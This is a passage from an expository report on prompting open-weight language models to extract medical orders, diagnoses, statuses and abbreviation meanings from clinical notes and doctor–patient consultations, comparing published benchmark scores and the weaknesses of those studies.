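Qwen3 32B with two demonstrations gave the best open-weight result, about seven points behind GPT-4. It beat GPT-4 on reasons and trailed it most on provenance. The team ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off and in a compressed form that stores each parameter in roughly 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This version takes up about 20 GB of memory, so it could just about run on one 24 GB card like those in Lausanne.

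No system in the table is accurate enough to place orders without a doctor checking them. With a match score of 73.4, Qwen missed or invented roughly one order in four, even though the pairing is lenient about details. The type scores are close to the match scores, so once a system had found an order, it nearly always got the type right. Llama 4 Scout tended to list too many orders, returning about 425 for the 100 test consultations, while the 100 development consultations contain only 255 true ones.

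The published accounts disagree about how many teams took part. Corbeil and colleagues report six, while Karim and Uzuner report 17 teams and 105 submissions, as does Mehta (2025) in *PNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, the paper on the Gemini system. The larger number may include teams that submitted results but were not in the final ranking. Scout therefore placed fifth out of either six or 17 teams.

Mehta calls the Gemini prompt zero-shot, but it ends with an excerpt from a consultation and its finished JSON, which makes it one-shot.

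### What one demonstration added

Karim and Uzuner, who entered as MasonNLP, used general Llama models with no medical pretraining. Their first prompt asked only for the four fields, and the model returned long free text that was hard to parse. They then gave the model the role of a clinical assistant, defined each field, and told it to write "null" for anything missing. When they asked for strict JSON, the model often added extra keys or comments, so they switched to one comma-separated line per order. Their resolver discarded any line it could not repair.

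They tested this design in three configurations:

| | Description | Reason | Type | Provenance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 30.2 | 14.0 | 40.8 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout, zero-shot | 36.8 | 15.6 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, one-shot | 39.1 | 19.8 | 50.9 | 41.3 | 37.8 |

Switching to the newer, larger model added 4.5 points, and one demonstration added another 5.3. About half of the gain from the demonstration came from provenance, which rose by 11 points. The remaining errors included missing reasons, incomplete provenance, scheduling phrases misread as follow-up visits, and invented orders.

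It is not certain what the demonstration contained. Karim and Uzuner describe a training consultation followed by its correct output, but the organisers list the prompt in their ranking as "One shot w/o orders". If the organisers are right, the demonstration may have contained no orders, in which case the gain would have come mostly from the layout. That would fit the GPT-3 results, in which a demonstration with a wrong answer helped as much as one with a correct answer.

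The dataset paper also reports tests of small open-weight models on the 100 development consultations, with zero, one and two demonstrations. The table shows the mean of the description, reason and type scores and lists provenance separately.

| Development set | Zero-shot | One-shot | Two-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B), three text and type fields | 29.9 | 40.9 | 43.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B), provenance | 18.3 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
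| Llama 3 8B, three text and type fields | 40.9 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, provenance | 9.5 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Demonstrations helped here too, though Llama 3 8B gained little from the first one. Its provenance score fell, whereas Scout's had risen, perhaps because the teams presented the transcript differently. Karim and Uzuner printed the turn number at the start of every line, so the model only had to copy it. The organisers asked for line numbers in their prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4o scored about 1 on provenance, while o1-mini, a closed model that reasons before answering, scored 43.2 zero-shot. This gap would make sense if the models had to count the lines themselves.

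On the same development set, Scout averaged 42.3 on the description, reason and type fields with one demonstration, while the older and smaller Llama 3 8B averaged 46.6 with two. Scout's low ranking is therefore probably due in part to its prompt.

The team got much better results from Scout in 2026 on a follow-up task, *MEDIQA-SYNUR @ ClinicalNLP 2026*, which used synthetic nurse dictations. In *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, Karim and Uzuner (2026) had models fill a schema of 193 possible observations, such as oxygen saturation or pain severity. Scout's F1 was 61.3 with a zero-shot prompt containing the whole schema. It rose to 72.5 when the prompt also included the most similar of 122 labelled training dictations, and to 73.2 when the team then cut the schema to the likely observations. GPT-5.2, a closed model, went from 77.3 zero-shot to 80.3 with retrieved examples.

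The scores are not comparable with those for medical orders, but retrieval added 11 points, about twice what one demonstration had added in 2025. The dictations average 192 words, so a prompt can hold many of them, and the team tried up to 50. A consultation is several times longer, and the teams in the 2025 task used only one or two demonstrations.

### Instructions and model size

GPT-4o scored 30.1 with the simple prompt, and GPT-4, another closed model from the same family, scored 60.2 with WangLab's detailed one. WangLab's prompt defined the transcript, the four order types and every output field, and gave rules and examples for the types and reasons. The gap between the scores overstates the effect of these instructions. Half of it comes from provenance, on which GPT-4o scored 1.0. On the other three fields, GPT-4o averaged 39.7 and GPT-4 averaged 59.3. WangLab also used constrained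 decoding and a different model.

Mehta's tests are better evidence because they used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, throughout. In the final prompt, written after 12 rounds of revision, Mehta told the model to ignore tentative suggestions, patients' own ideas and treatments that the doctor was only continuing, and then to check each possible order against the rules before writing the JSON. Mehta removed parts of the prompt one at a time and tried a version with minimal instructions.

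| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 60.1 |
| Without the rules for hard cases | 57.9 |
| Without the self-check | 57.2 |
| Without the worked example | 54.8 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 51.8 |
| Minimal instructions | 47.2 |

Instructions raised the score by about 13 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped Gemini, but a similar approach made MedGemma much worse. Mehta reports running these tests on the development set, but the full prompt's score matches its official test score to four digits, so the paper may have mixed up the two sets. The differences between prompts are large enough to matter whichever set was used.

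Corbeil and colleagues instead emphasise model size, reporting a correlation of 0.981 between the number of parameters in the open-weight models and their final scores. Calculating the correlation from just five systems, the four open-weight entries and the MediPhi baseline, gives the same figure. Each system used a different prompt, and the teams with larger models may also have written better prompts.

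The result also depends on how one counts Scout's parameters. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each word it processes. It has about 109 billion parameters in total, and the 17 billion in its name are the active ones. Using the total instead of the active count lowers the correlation from 0.981 to 0.34. Neither count is clearly the right measure of size, because the active count determines how much computation each word takes and the total determines how much memory the hospital needs.

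A direct comparison on the development set also weakens the argument that larger models do better. MedGemma 4B scored 43.6 with one demonstration, slightly ahead of Scout's 41.8, though medical pretraining or a better prompt could explain the difference. Small models did come last in the ranking, and MedGemma 27B beat its 4B version by a wide margin, but on different test data. A hospital can't use this ranking to decide whether to buy a larger GPU or spend a few weeks on the prompt.

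No ranked team fine-tuned the model it submitted. Mehta first trained several encoder-based systems, but the best of them scored about 13 points below the Gemini prompt. The organisers consider the dataset, which has only about 60 training consultations, too small for much fine-tuning.

### Reusing the data and moving to real consultations

Anyone testing a new model on these consultations should check the files first. In *SIMORD*, a corrected copy of the dataset, mkieffer found that the original provenance numbers usually run past the end of the transcript. One consultation has 61 speaker turns, but the annotations attribute an order for amoxicillin to turns 91 and 97. The words are in turns 45 and 51, so a model that cited the right turns would score zero. The released training file also has 63 consultations instead of 64, and 25 of the 100 test consultations come from ACI-Bench's own training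 set, so a model fine-tuned on ACI-Bench may have seen a quarter of the test.

Mock consultations are probably also easier than real ones. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, wrote clinic notes from transcripts with a zero-shot prompt. The notes contained 86.7% of the facts in the reference notes for ACI-Bench and 81.5% for PriMock57, both sets of mock consultations, but only 45.9% for 3,000 real primary-care visits in the United States.

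Speech recognition errors explain very little of the missing information in the real visits. The team used a language model to classify the missing facts, and it attributed 0.8% to these errors, 33% to information that was only in the patient's record, such as doses, and 32% to examination findings that nobody said aloud. A list of orders needs less of this information than a full note, so the drop for orders may be smaller. But a system can't extract a dose from the conversation if the doctor only says "same dose as last time".

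Cohen and colleagues also tested order extraction on MEDIQA-OE transcripts after removing or blurring some details. Letting the system ask the doctor up to five short questions improved the results when doctors' statements were missing, vague or in lay language. The "doctor" was a simulation with access to the correct list of orders, so real doctors' answers would probably help less.

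## Information the text implies but does not state

Doctors and patients leave a lot unsaid because the other person in the room already understands it. Someone reading the text must infer this implied information from context. The invented examples below show four ways information can be implied.

| What is missing | Invented example | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| The link between an order and its reason | A patient mentions constant thirst. Ten turns later, the doctor orders an A1c, a blood test for diabetes. | Reason for the A1c: thirst |
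| The diagnosis | "Takes levothyroxine 75 micrograms daily." | Hypothyroidism |
| The connection between distant passages | In turn 12 a patient complains that lisinopril causes a cough. In turn 80 the doctor suggests "losartan instead". | Losartan started, lisinopril stopped, with turns 12 and 80 as evidence |
| The status | "Mother had breast cancer at 50." | Family history, not the patient's own diagnosis |

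One or two demonstrations mostly show a model the output format. They can't show every inference an annotator would make, so the model instead copies the text next to the drug or test, or relies on general medical knowledge.

### Reasons that nobody ties to the order

In the thirst example, a model may leave the reason blank, or it may enter "to check blood sugar", which is the purpose of every A1c rather than this patient's reason for having one. Karim and Uzuner found the second error in Llama 4 Scout's one-shot output, which gave "to review lab results" as the reason for the blood test prompted by a high white cell count.

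The demonstration can encourage the error if its only order is "Lasix for your shortness of breath", because the reason is in the same sentence as the drug and nothing in the prompt shows the model that it may need to look further back. A better demonstration would include one order whose reason comes several turns earlier and one with no reason. The instruction could define the reason as the symptom, result or diagnosis that led to the order, and exclude descriptions of what the test measures. Karim and Uzuner got less generic reasons after they defined the fields and gave the model a role, though they made both changes together.

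Reason was the weakest field for three of the five open-weight systems that Corbeil and colleagues scored on the consultations. The two smallest, Llama 3.2 3.2B and the MediPhi 3.8B baseline, scored even lower on provenance. A low field score can reflect missed orders as well as errors in the field itself, because a system that misses an order also loses the points for its reason. Dividing a field score by the match score roughly estimates the score on only the orders that the system found.

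| Model and prompt | Reason, all orders | Reason, found orders | Provenance, found orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed), reported as zero-shot, with reasoning | 41.3 | 54 | 79 |
| Qwen3 32B, two-shot | 35.6 | 49 | 66 |
| MedGemma 27B, one-shot | 30.5 | 45 | 78 |
| GPT-4 (closed), zero-shot | 29.5 | 36 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Scout, one-shot | 19.8 | 36 | 74 |
| MediPhi 3.8B, one-shot | 19.5 | 45 | 32 |
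| Llama 3.2 3.2B, one-shot | 9.0 | 29 | 18 |

On this measure Scout did as well as GPT-4 on reasons, so the ten-point gap between them comes from the orders that Scout missed or invented. The comparison probably favors the weaker systems a little, since the orders they found may have been the easy ones.

Even the best of these figures looks poor, partly because of the data and the scoring. Scout left the reason blank in 57 of its roughly 425 test orders (13.3%), and Karim and Uzuner treat these blanks as a sign that it struggles with implied reasons. However, about a fifth of the true orders have no reason. If the same were true of the orders Scout returned, about 85 should have been blank, more than the 57 it left. Scout may therefore have sometimes supplied a reason where the annotators had recorded none. The organisers had not released the test labels, so the team could not check.

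Corbeil and colleagues think scores for reasons are low because reasons are scattered through the conversation and because the field is optional, which leaves fewer annotated examples. They add that the scoring penalises empty values, but don't explain whether a system gets credit for correctly leaving a reason blank. If not, no system could score much above 80 in the "found orders" column.

Scoring by word overlap also penalizes correct paraphrases. A model that answers "hyperlipidaemia" where the annotator wrote "high cholesterol" scores zero, although the two terms mean nearly the same thing. A hospital that cares about reasons would learn more from a clinician marking 50 of them as right, wrong or missing than from the ROUGE score.

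### Evidence in distant passages

In the lisinopril example, the order is easy to find because it names losartan. The complaint about the cough comes 68 turns earlier and never mentions losartan. A model that reads only the later turn can still extract the order, but it will miss the reason for it and half of the evidence, and it may leave lisinopril on the list of active drugs.

Karim and Uzuner saw partial evidence of this kind in Scout's output. For a lipid panel, the model cited turn 100 when the annotators had listed turns 98 and 100. They concluded that the model usually finds the turn that confirms an order and can miss an earlier one that explains it. Another 46 of the test orders (10.8%) had no provenance. The annotators usually listed only one or two turns per order, in consultations of up to 290 turns, so missing a single turn lowers the provenance score a lot.

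The prompt can ask for every turn that supports any field, including the one where the patient describes the problem. The demonstration should then contain at least one order with two supporting turns that are far apart. Another option, which these teams did not test, is to extract the orders first and then ask separately about each one, "Why did the doctor order this, and which turns show it?"

Large models have an advantage over BERT-type encoders here, because most encoders can read only a short stretch of text at once. O'Brien Del Campo, Lituiev and colleagues (2026), in *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes*, extracted 12 fields from the notes of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. One field was whether the patient was eligible for a transplant, which doctors often convey over several sentences or paragraphs. Prompted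 Llama 3 models reached an average F1 of 0.82 in their best configuration, compared with 0.65 for a set of BERT models. The BERT models had been trained on clinical notes but not on myeloma notes, so this comparison does not show how well a BERT model fine-tuned on the same fields would do.

### Diagnoses that appear only as a drug or a lab value

A patient who takes levothyroxine almost certainly has an underactive thyroid. Metformin is weaker evidence of diabetes, because doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome, and apixaban could indicate either atrial fibrillation or a blood clot. A model can therefore miss a diagnosis that any doctor would recognise, or record one that the patient does not have.

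A demonstration can lead the model to infer too little or too much. If every diagnosis in the example note appears by name, the model may extract only named diagnoses. If the example infers diabetes from metformin, the model may start inferring a diagnosis from every drug. Listing the permitted inferences in the prompt is safer, such as "levothyroxine counts as hypothyroidism; metformin alone does not count as diabetes". The schema can also include a field that marks each diagnosis as stated or inferred, so that a reviewer can check only the inferred ones.

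The hospital first has to decide whether it wants the model to make inferences. For the heart and lung symptoms, Bai and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to extract only what the note stated, and precision rose. In that study, recording high blood pressure from a reading of 165/95 counted as an error, but a researcher looking for untreated hypertension would want that entry.

Mukherjee and colleagues chose a task in which some diagnoses have to be inferred from drugs or test results, but they did not score those diagnoses separately. Human readers may also differ in how freely they infer. The resident who labelled the MIMIC notes marked peptic ulcer disease in 47 of 200 patients, while the medical student who labelled the NIH notes marked it in 8 of 180. The two hospitals treat different patients, which may explain the difference, but it could also arise if one reader counted acid-reducing drugs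 as evidence of an ulcer and the other did not. Because each set of notes had only one reader, there is no way to tell.

In the same study, the open-weight models had better precision and recall on longer notes, after adjustment for the model's size, family and age. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that longer notes repeat facts or state them more explicitly. If so, a diagnosis may be harder for a model to extract from a short note that only implies it than from a long one that states it repeatedly.

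### Status: current, past, stopped, denied, conditional or a relative's

Status errors are more dangerous than missing reasons because the wrong entry looks right. The drug or disease really is in the note.

| Status | Invented sentence | Likely wrong entry | Instruction that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | "Asthma, well controlled on her inhaler." | No asthma | Count a controlled condition as current |
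| Past | "Pneumonia in 2019." | Current pneumonia | Mark an illness that has ended as past |
| Stopped | "Sertraline made him sick, so he now takes mirtazapine." | Sertraline, active | Mark a drug as stopped if another has replaced it |
| Denied | "No fevers, cough or night sweats." | Night sweats | Apply "no" to every item in the list |
| Conditional | "Start prednisone if the rash spreads." | Prednisone, active | Leave out treatment that depends on a future event |
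| A relative's | "Father had a stroke at 60." | Stroke in the patient | Put relatives' conditions in a separate field |

A typical one-shot prompt covers two or three of the schema's six labels. When a demonstration for GPT-3 left out one of the allowed labels, the model rarely used that label, so a demonstration for this schema should contain all six. An ordinary note seldom contains them all, but a prompt writer can invent a short one that does.

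*Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) measured which statuses are hardest to identify. The team used hospital notes from a 2010 competition, in which annotators labelled the status of 12,592 medical conditions. They prompted GPT-4o with definitions of the statuses and a sample input, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on the competition's training notes.

| Status | Number in the test set | GPT-4o (closed), prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
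|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 8,622 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Absent | 2,594 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Possible | 652 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Hypothetical | 445 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Someone else's | 131 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The team left out another 148 conditional mentions, such as breathlessness that occurs only on the stairs, because they are easy to confuse with hypothetical ones. The annotators used "hypothetical" in an unusual way, applying it to the pain in "one to two tablets every four hours as needed for pain", which a reader could just as well call present. A model can learn this convention by fine-tuning on thousands of labels, but probably not from a one-line definition.

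The comparison has weaknesses. Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells the fine-tuned models, and they replaced medical terms in the notes before sending them to GPT-4o. They also did not test an open-weight model with a prompt alone. In their data, 95% of the words that indicate a condition's status were within nine words before the condition or 15 words after it. The fine-tuned Llama did better with two sentences on either side of the condition than with the whole document. A short window would work poorly for reasons, which can be many turns away, so a hospital may do best with separate prompts for status and for reasons. A short window can also cut off a heading such as "Family history", in which case the code should add it back.

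### Negation in full sentences and in shorthand

Prompted models now handle ordinary negation well, but they are less reliable when doctors use shorthand. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (October 2026) tested this on 1,200 English radiology reports from a hospital group in Taiwan. The models had to delete every negated passage, and the team checked whether they had correctly removed or kept 12 alert words, such as "fracture" and "metastasis". The last two columns below show the share of negated alert words that each model removed.

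| Model | F1 | Full-sentence negation | Shorthand negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight), 10-shot | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.815 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat (closed), 10-shot | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| Bio_ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned on 4,200 reports | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.968 |

Gemma missed nearly one in five shorthand negations, such as "(–) Metastasis" and "Dense MCA sign: No", even though the ten demonstrations covered both shorthand and full sentences. In a system that highlights urgent findings, each miss would produce a false alarm. The test contained only 169 shorthand cases. The team also checked the prompt against GPT-5.3 Chat while writing it, which may have put Gemma at a disadvantage, but when they adapted the prompt to Gemma, its zero-shot F1 on about 80 development reports fell slightly, from 0.878 to 0.858.

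The team also had to decide how to handle uncertain findings. They treated "infarct cannot be excluded" as a positive finding because a doctor should see it, but removed the infarct in "suggest MRI to exclude hyperacute infarct if indicated" when the report recorded no sign of one. Another hospital could reasonably choose differently, and a prompt that only mentions "negated findings" leaves the choice to the model.

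In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, a Mistral model prompted zero-shot scored well below a fine-tuned German BERT on German emergency notes, especially where negation depended on context.

### Stopped drugs

Even a doctor can find it hard to tell from a note whether a patient still takes a drug. Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, studied why patients stop taking diabetes drugs and statins. Many notes recorded only that a drug "had no effect" or "caused diarrhea", without mentioning that the patient had stopped. The team therefore used prescription records to find patients who had not bought the drug for a year, then looked for the reason in notes written during that year. They could count a complaint about the drug as a reason for stopping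 because they already knew from the prescription records that the patient had stopped.

One study ran Llama 3.1 70B locally to extract reasons for stopping diabetes drugs and statins. The prompt included ten demonstrations chosen by a clinician, and software enforced the output format. The model found 625 cases for diabetes drugs and 233 for statins. A medical expert checked 100 cases from each group and accepted the extracted reason in 95 of the diabetes cases and 96 of the statin cases. Nearly three quarters of the reasons for stopping diabetes drugs had wording that occurred only once in the data, so a list of fixed phrases would have missed most of them.

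Recall is much less certain. For each drug group, the expert also read 100 notes in which the model had found no reason, and found one missed reason for diabetes drugs and two for statins. Scaling these misses up to all the notes gives an estimated recall of 0.91 for diabetes drugs and 0.82 for statins, but the plausible range for statins runs from 0.57 to 0.97. Some of the accepted reasons may also be coincidences, since a patient can have diarrhoea and stop metformin for a different reason.

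The model did worse when it had to classify whether the doctor or the patient had stopped the drug. Accuracy was 80% for diabetes drugs and 67% for statins. For statins, the kappa between the model and the expert was 0.45, compared with 0.65 between two experts. Estonian doctors often write phrases like "statins - stopped", which leave out who made the decision, and these caused a disproportionate share of the errors. The schema allowed "unspecified", which is the right answer if the rest of the note gives no clue. But the model received only the short phrase it had extracted earlier, about 78 characters on average, so it could not use clues elsewhere in the note. Giving it the surrounding paragraph would be an easy change to test.

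An older result suggests that explicit rules matter more than demonstrations for drug status. Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models*, asked Llama 2 whether patients were taking each drug. Accuracy was 0.64 with a zero-shot prompt built from rules, 0.58 with a simple question and 0.42 with two demonstrations. The paper's text describes few-shot prompting as an improvement on this task, but its results table shows the reverse for Llama 2. Current models are far better, and the Estonian results show that ten demonstrations picked by a clinician can work well.

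Social history raises the same questions of status, because "smoker" can mean someone who smokes now or someone who quit in 1995. There is little evidence on this. In the Italian lung cancer study, demonstrations from the hospital's own records helped Llama 3.1 8B extract smoking history. In the NIH study, the zero-shot open-weight models did very poorly at identifying drug abuse, which few of the patients had.

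### A model's error or an unclear question

Suppose a note contains "depression in her twenties, no treatment since", and the question is whether the patient has depression. If a model answers yes and an annotator answers no, their answers differ because the question doesn't specify whether past depression counts, not because they interpret the note differently.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested 46 models with a prompt that did not tell them to distinguish conditions active on admission from those in the patient's past history, and they caution that the models may not have done so on their own. The errors that lower their precision figures therefore include both misreadings and defensible answers to an unclear question, and readers cannot tell from the published scores how many there are of each.

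Writing the time limit into the prompt removes much of the ambiguity. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* used Llama 3 8B to extract the symptoms that brought patients to hospital, giving it only the section on the present illness. The zero-shot prompt told the model to leave out anything the patient denied, include symptoms from the days to weeks before admission, and ignore earlier hospital stays.

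A hospital can also check which problem it has by asking two clinicians who have not seen the annotation guidelines to label 30 notes using the prompt. If they disagree with the reference labels in the same places as the model, the prompt needs another rule. If they agree with the labels and the model does not, the model is misreading the notes, and a demonstration of the difficult case or a larger model may help.

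### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Asking a model to reason before it answers usually lowered scores in the largest test of the approach, although implied information seems to call for such reasoning. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, including extraction, classification and question answering. They gave each model two zero-shot prompts, one that asked for only the answer and one that told it to work step by step. Scores fell with the step-by-step prompt for 82 of the 95 models. Llama 4 Scout went from 35.1 to 29.4, and Llama 3.3 70B from 39.9 to 36.8. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points.

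When the team compared the two prompts on the same notes, the loss grew with the length of the reasoning and was smaller when the reasoning kept to the medical concepts in the note. On three diagnosis and mortality prediction tasks, OpenAI's o3 model found unsupported claims in the reasoning of 25% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers and 8% of GPT-4o's. A clinician who reviewed a sample saw cases where the reasoning treated a past condition as a current one, so extra steps can introduce the status errors they are supposed to prevent.

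Some newer models have a built-in thinking mode, which their developers trained to reason before answering. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3 with this mode on and off:

| Zero-shot score | Thinking off, plain prompt | Thinking off, step-by-step prompt | Thinking on, plain prompt | Thinking on, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
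| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |

Built-in thinking raised scores at every model size, most of all for the 8B model, which scored about as high with it as the 32B model did without it. The step-by-step instruction lowered scores whether thinking was on or off. These scores are averages over many kinds of task, and Wu and colleagues did not test few-shot prompts or score implied information separately.

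The myeloma study did separate easy fields from hard ones, and its result was more favourable. O'Brien Del Campo and colleagues wrote a plain prompt and a step-by-step prompt for each field and refined them on 125 development notes. Step-by-step prompts helped more on the harder fields, which the team identified by how often two human readers disagreed. Model size had a stronger effect than prompt design, and the larger Llama 3 70B also gained most on the hard fields.

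The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues added one general instruction to every task, and most of those tasks may not have needed any inference, while the myeloma team told the model how to approach one particular field. The kind of inference also seems to matter. In Sivarajkumar and colleagues' tests, step-by-step prompting gave Llama 2 its best accuracy on linking doses and other details to drugs, at 0.72. On whether the patient was taking the drug, it reached only 0.52, well below the prompt with explicit rules.

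On the consultations, reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but multi-step prompts hurt MedGemma. Qwen3 32B, which had the best open-weight score on the reasons for orders, ran with its thinking mode off. Running it on the same two-shot prompt with thinking on would be the most direct test of whether reasoning helps an open-weight model work out why a doctor ordered something.

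## Ambiguous terms and abbreviations

A model can misread a fact stated outright in a note when a word or abbreviation has more than one meaning. Extraction systems seldom output the expansion of an abbreviation, so the error appears only as a wrong field. For example, if "MS" stands for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and the model reads it as multiple sclerosis, the patient ends up in the wrong registry.

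Clinicians abbreviate because they are short of time, according to the review *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* (2024). Colleagues in the same specialty usually understand the abbreviations, but other readers have to infer their meaning. *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) describes a case in which a clinician read "CA", written for cancer, as cardiac arrest. The patient received unnecessary resuscitation, and chemotherapy was delayed.

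### Standard abbreviations, local shorthand and ordinary words

Some abbreviations have several standard meanings. PT can mean patient, physical therapy, prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test) or posterior tibial. A model's training data probably included all of these meanings, so the model has to choose the right one.

Local shorthand is harder because the model may never have learned it. AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") occurs 10,766 times in the discharge notes of MIMIC-IV, which come from one Boston hospital. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) estimate in *Diagnosing our datasets* that it has that meaning in only 12 documents in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte public collection of training text. Kugic (2023) describes some German clinical acronyms as understandable "in a local scope only".

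Ordinary words can also have a special clinical meaning, or one that changes with context. One examination in the test data that Agrawal and colleagues used reads "Positive pulses, positive edema". The pulses are normal, but the edema, or swelling, is abnormal. "Stable" can describe vital signs, a tumour that has stopped growing, or chest pain that comes on predictably with exercise. Prompt writers seldom define such words, and software that looks for abbreviations misses them.

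### One line read in two clinics

Take this invented line:

> 58F w/ MS, more tired. 96% on RA. PT today. F/u 3/12.

| Text | Cardiology clinic | Neurology clinic |
|---|---|---|
| MS | mitral stenosis | multiple sclerosis |
| 96% on RA | oxygen level on room air | oxygen level on room air |
| PT today | prothrombin time, a lab test | physical therapy |
| F/u 3/12 | follow-up in three months, or on a date | follow-up in three months, or on a date |

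RA can also mean rheumatoid arthritis or right atrium, but "96% on" rules those out in either clinic. MS and PT have no such clue beside them. Tiredness is common in both mitral stenosis and multiple sclerosis. Some patients with mitral stenosis take warfarin, which requires regular clotting tests, and many people with multiple sclerosis have physical therapy, so the line makes sense either way. A mention of a heart murmur or of new lesions on a brain scan would settle it.

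Knowing the medical specialty does not help a model interpret "3/12". British doctors often write it to mean three months, an American would read it as March 12, and elsewhere it could mean 3 December. The model needs the hospital's convention to tell which is meant.

### Why rare senses lose to common ones

A model learns the meanings of an abbreviation from its training text, so the most frequent meaning starts with an advantage. Bayes' rule gives a rough description of what happens next:

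odds after reading the context = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the context would be under one meaning than under the other. Aithal and colleagues imagine 100 sentences containing "MS", of which 80 mean multiple sclerosis, 15 mitral stenosis and 5 morphine sulfate. Before any context, the odds of multiple sclerosis against mitral stenosis are 80 to 15, or about 5 to 1. "More tired" is about equally likely with either disease, so it barely changes the odds. If a certain kind of murmur is 50 times more likely in a note about mitral stenosis than in one about multiple sclerosis, its presence changes the odds to 750 to 80, or about 9 to 1, in favour of mitral stenosis. A language model does not do this calculation, but it also needs strong clues to choose a rare meaning. Aithal and colleagues call a case "overshadowed" when the correct meaning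 is not the most common one.

The starting odds come mostly from the internet, and a hospital's own odds can be very different. Jia and colleagues compared the two for 100 pieces of clinical jargon. Five of them show the range:

| Term | Meaning | Estimated documents in Dolma | Occurrences in MIMIC-IV notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
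| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 204,479 | 1,824 |

Across all 100 terms, the rank correlation between the two counts was 0.15 and not statistically significant. Models nevertheless did better on terms that are well covered online. On a separate set of acronyms, the correlation between the number of training documents and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model.

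The meaning of BM also varies with the type of website. Among the sampled Dolma documents, 92% of those that use BM for bone marrow were research papers, and 56% of those that use it for breast milk came from patient forums. Neither research papers nor forum posts closely resemble ward notes, where BM often means bowel movement.

### The 2022 test on 41 acronyms

The best-known test of this problem uses the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), which has 500 snippets of notes from four Minnesota hospitals for each of 75 acronyms. Agrawal and colleagues used a cleaned version with 41 acronyms and 18,164 snippets. They gave GPT-3 each snippet with a single instruction, such as "Expand the abbreviation: PA", and no list of possible meanings.

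GPT-3 returned the snippet with the abbreviation written out, so "PA pressure of 48/16" became "pulmonary artery pressure of 48/16". After the heading "LUNGS", it expanded CTA to "clear to auscultation", although CTA can also mean CT angiography, a scan of the blood vessels. The resolver then picked the listed meaning that shared the longest run of characters with the answer, so "right atria" counted as "right atrium".

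| Method, no labelled training examples | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Always the commonest meaning | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Latent Meaning Cells, pretrained on MIMIC notes | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 (closed), zero-shot | 0.86 | 0.69 |

GPT-3's accuracy is only seven points higher than that of a rule that ignores the note, but its macro F1 is 41 points higher. The imaginary "MS" sentences show why. A rule that always answers "multiple sclerosis" is right 80 times in 100. Its F1 is 0.89 for multiple sclerosis but 0 for each of the other two meanings, so its macro F1 is 0.30. Its accuracy of 0.80 and macro F1 of 0.30 are close to the 0.79 and 0.28 in the table. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might choose this rule over Latent Meaning Cells, and would then miss every patient with mitral stenosis.

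To check whether GPT-3 had memorised CASI, Agrawal and colleagues tested it on 50 previously unannotated acronyms from the same notes, and it expanded 47 correctly. It even correctly expanded two misspelled acronyms, including "SMIV" for SIMV, a ventilator setting. The 50 acronyms were easier than those in CASI, though, because many have only one clinical meaning.

CASI is also easier than many real notes. Doctors dictated most of its notes and typists transcribed them, so the notes probably contain less shorthand than those doctors type themselves. Some snippets also spell out the abbreviation. Jia and colleagues cite a text that mentions an "Enterocutaneous fistula" and later an "EC fistula".

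Always choosing the most common meaning was much less accurate on MIMIC, scoring 0.51 for the same 41 acronyms. Researchers built the MIMIC test using reverse substitution. They found passages where the doctor had written a term such as "physical therapy" in full, replaced it with "PT" and kept the original words as the label. A hospital can build a test from its own notes this way without paying annotators. The method does not work for shorthand that nobody writes out, and doctors may write a term in full precisely where the abbreviation would be confusing.

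### Open-weight models on clinical shorthand

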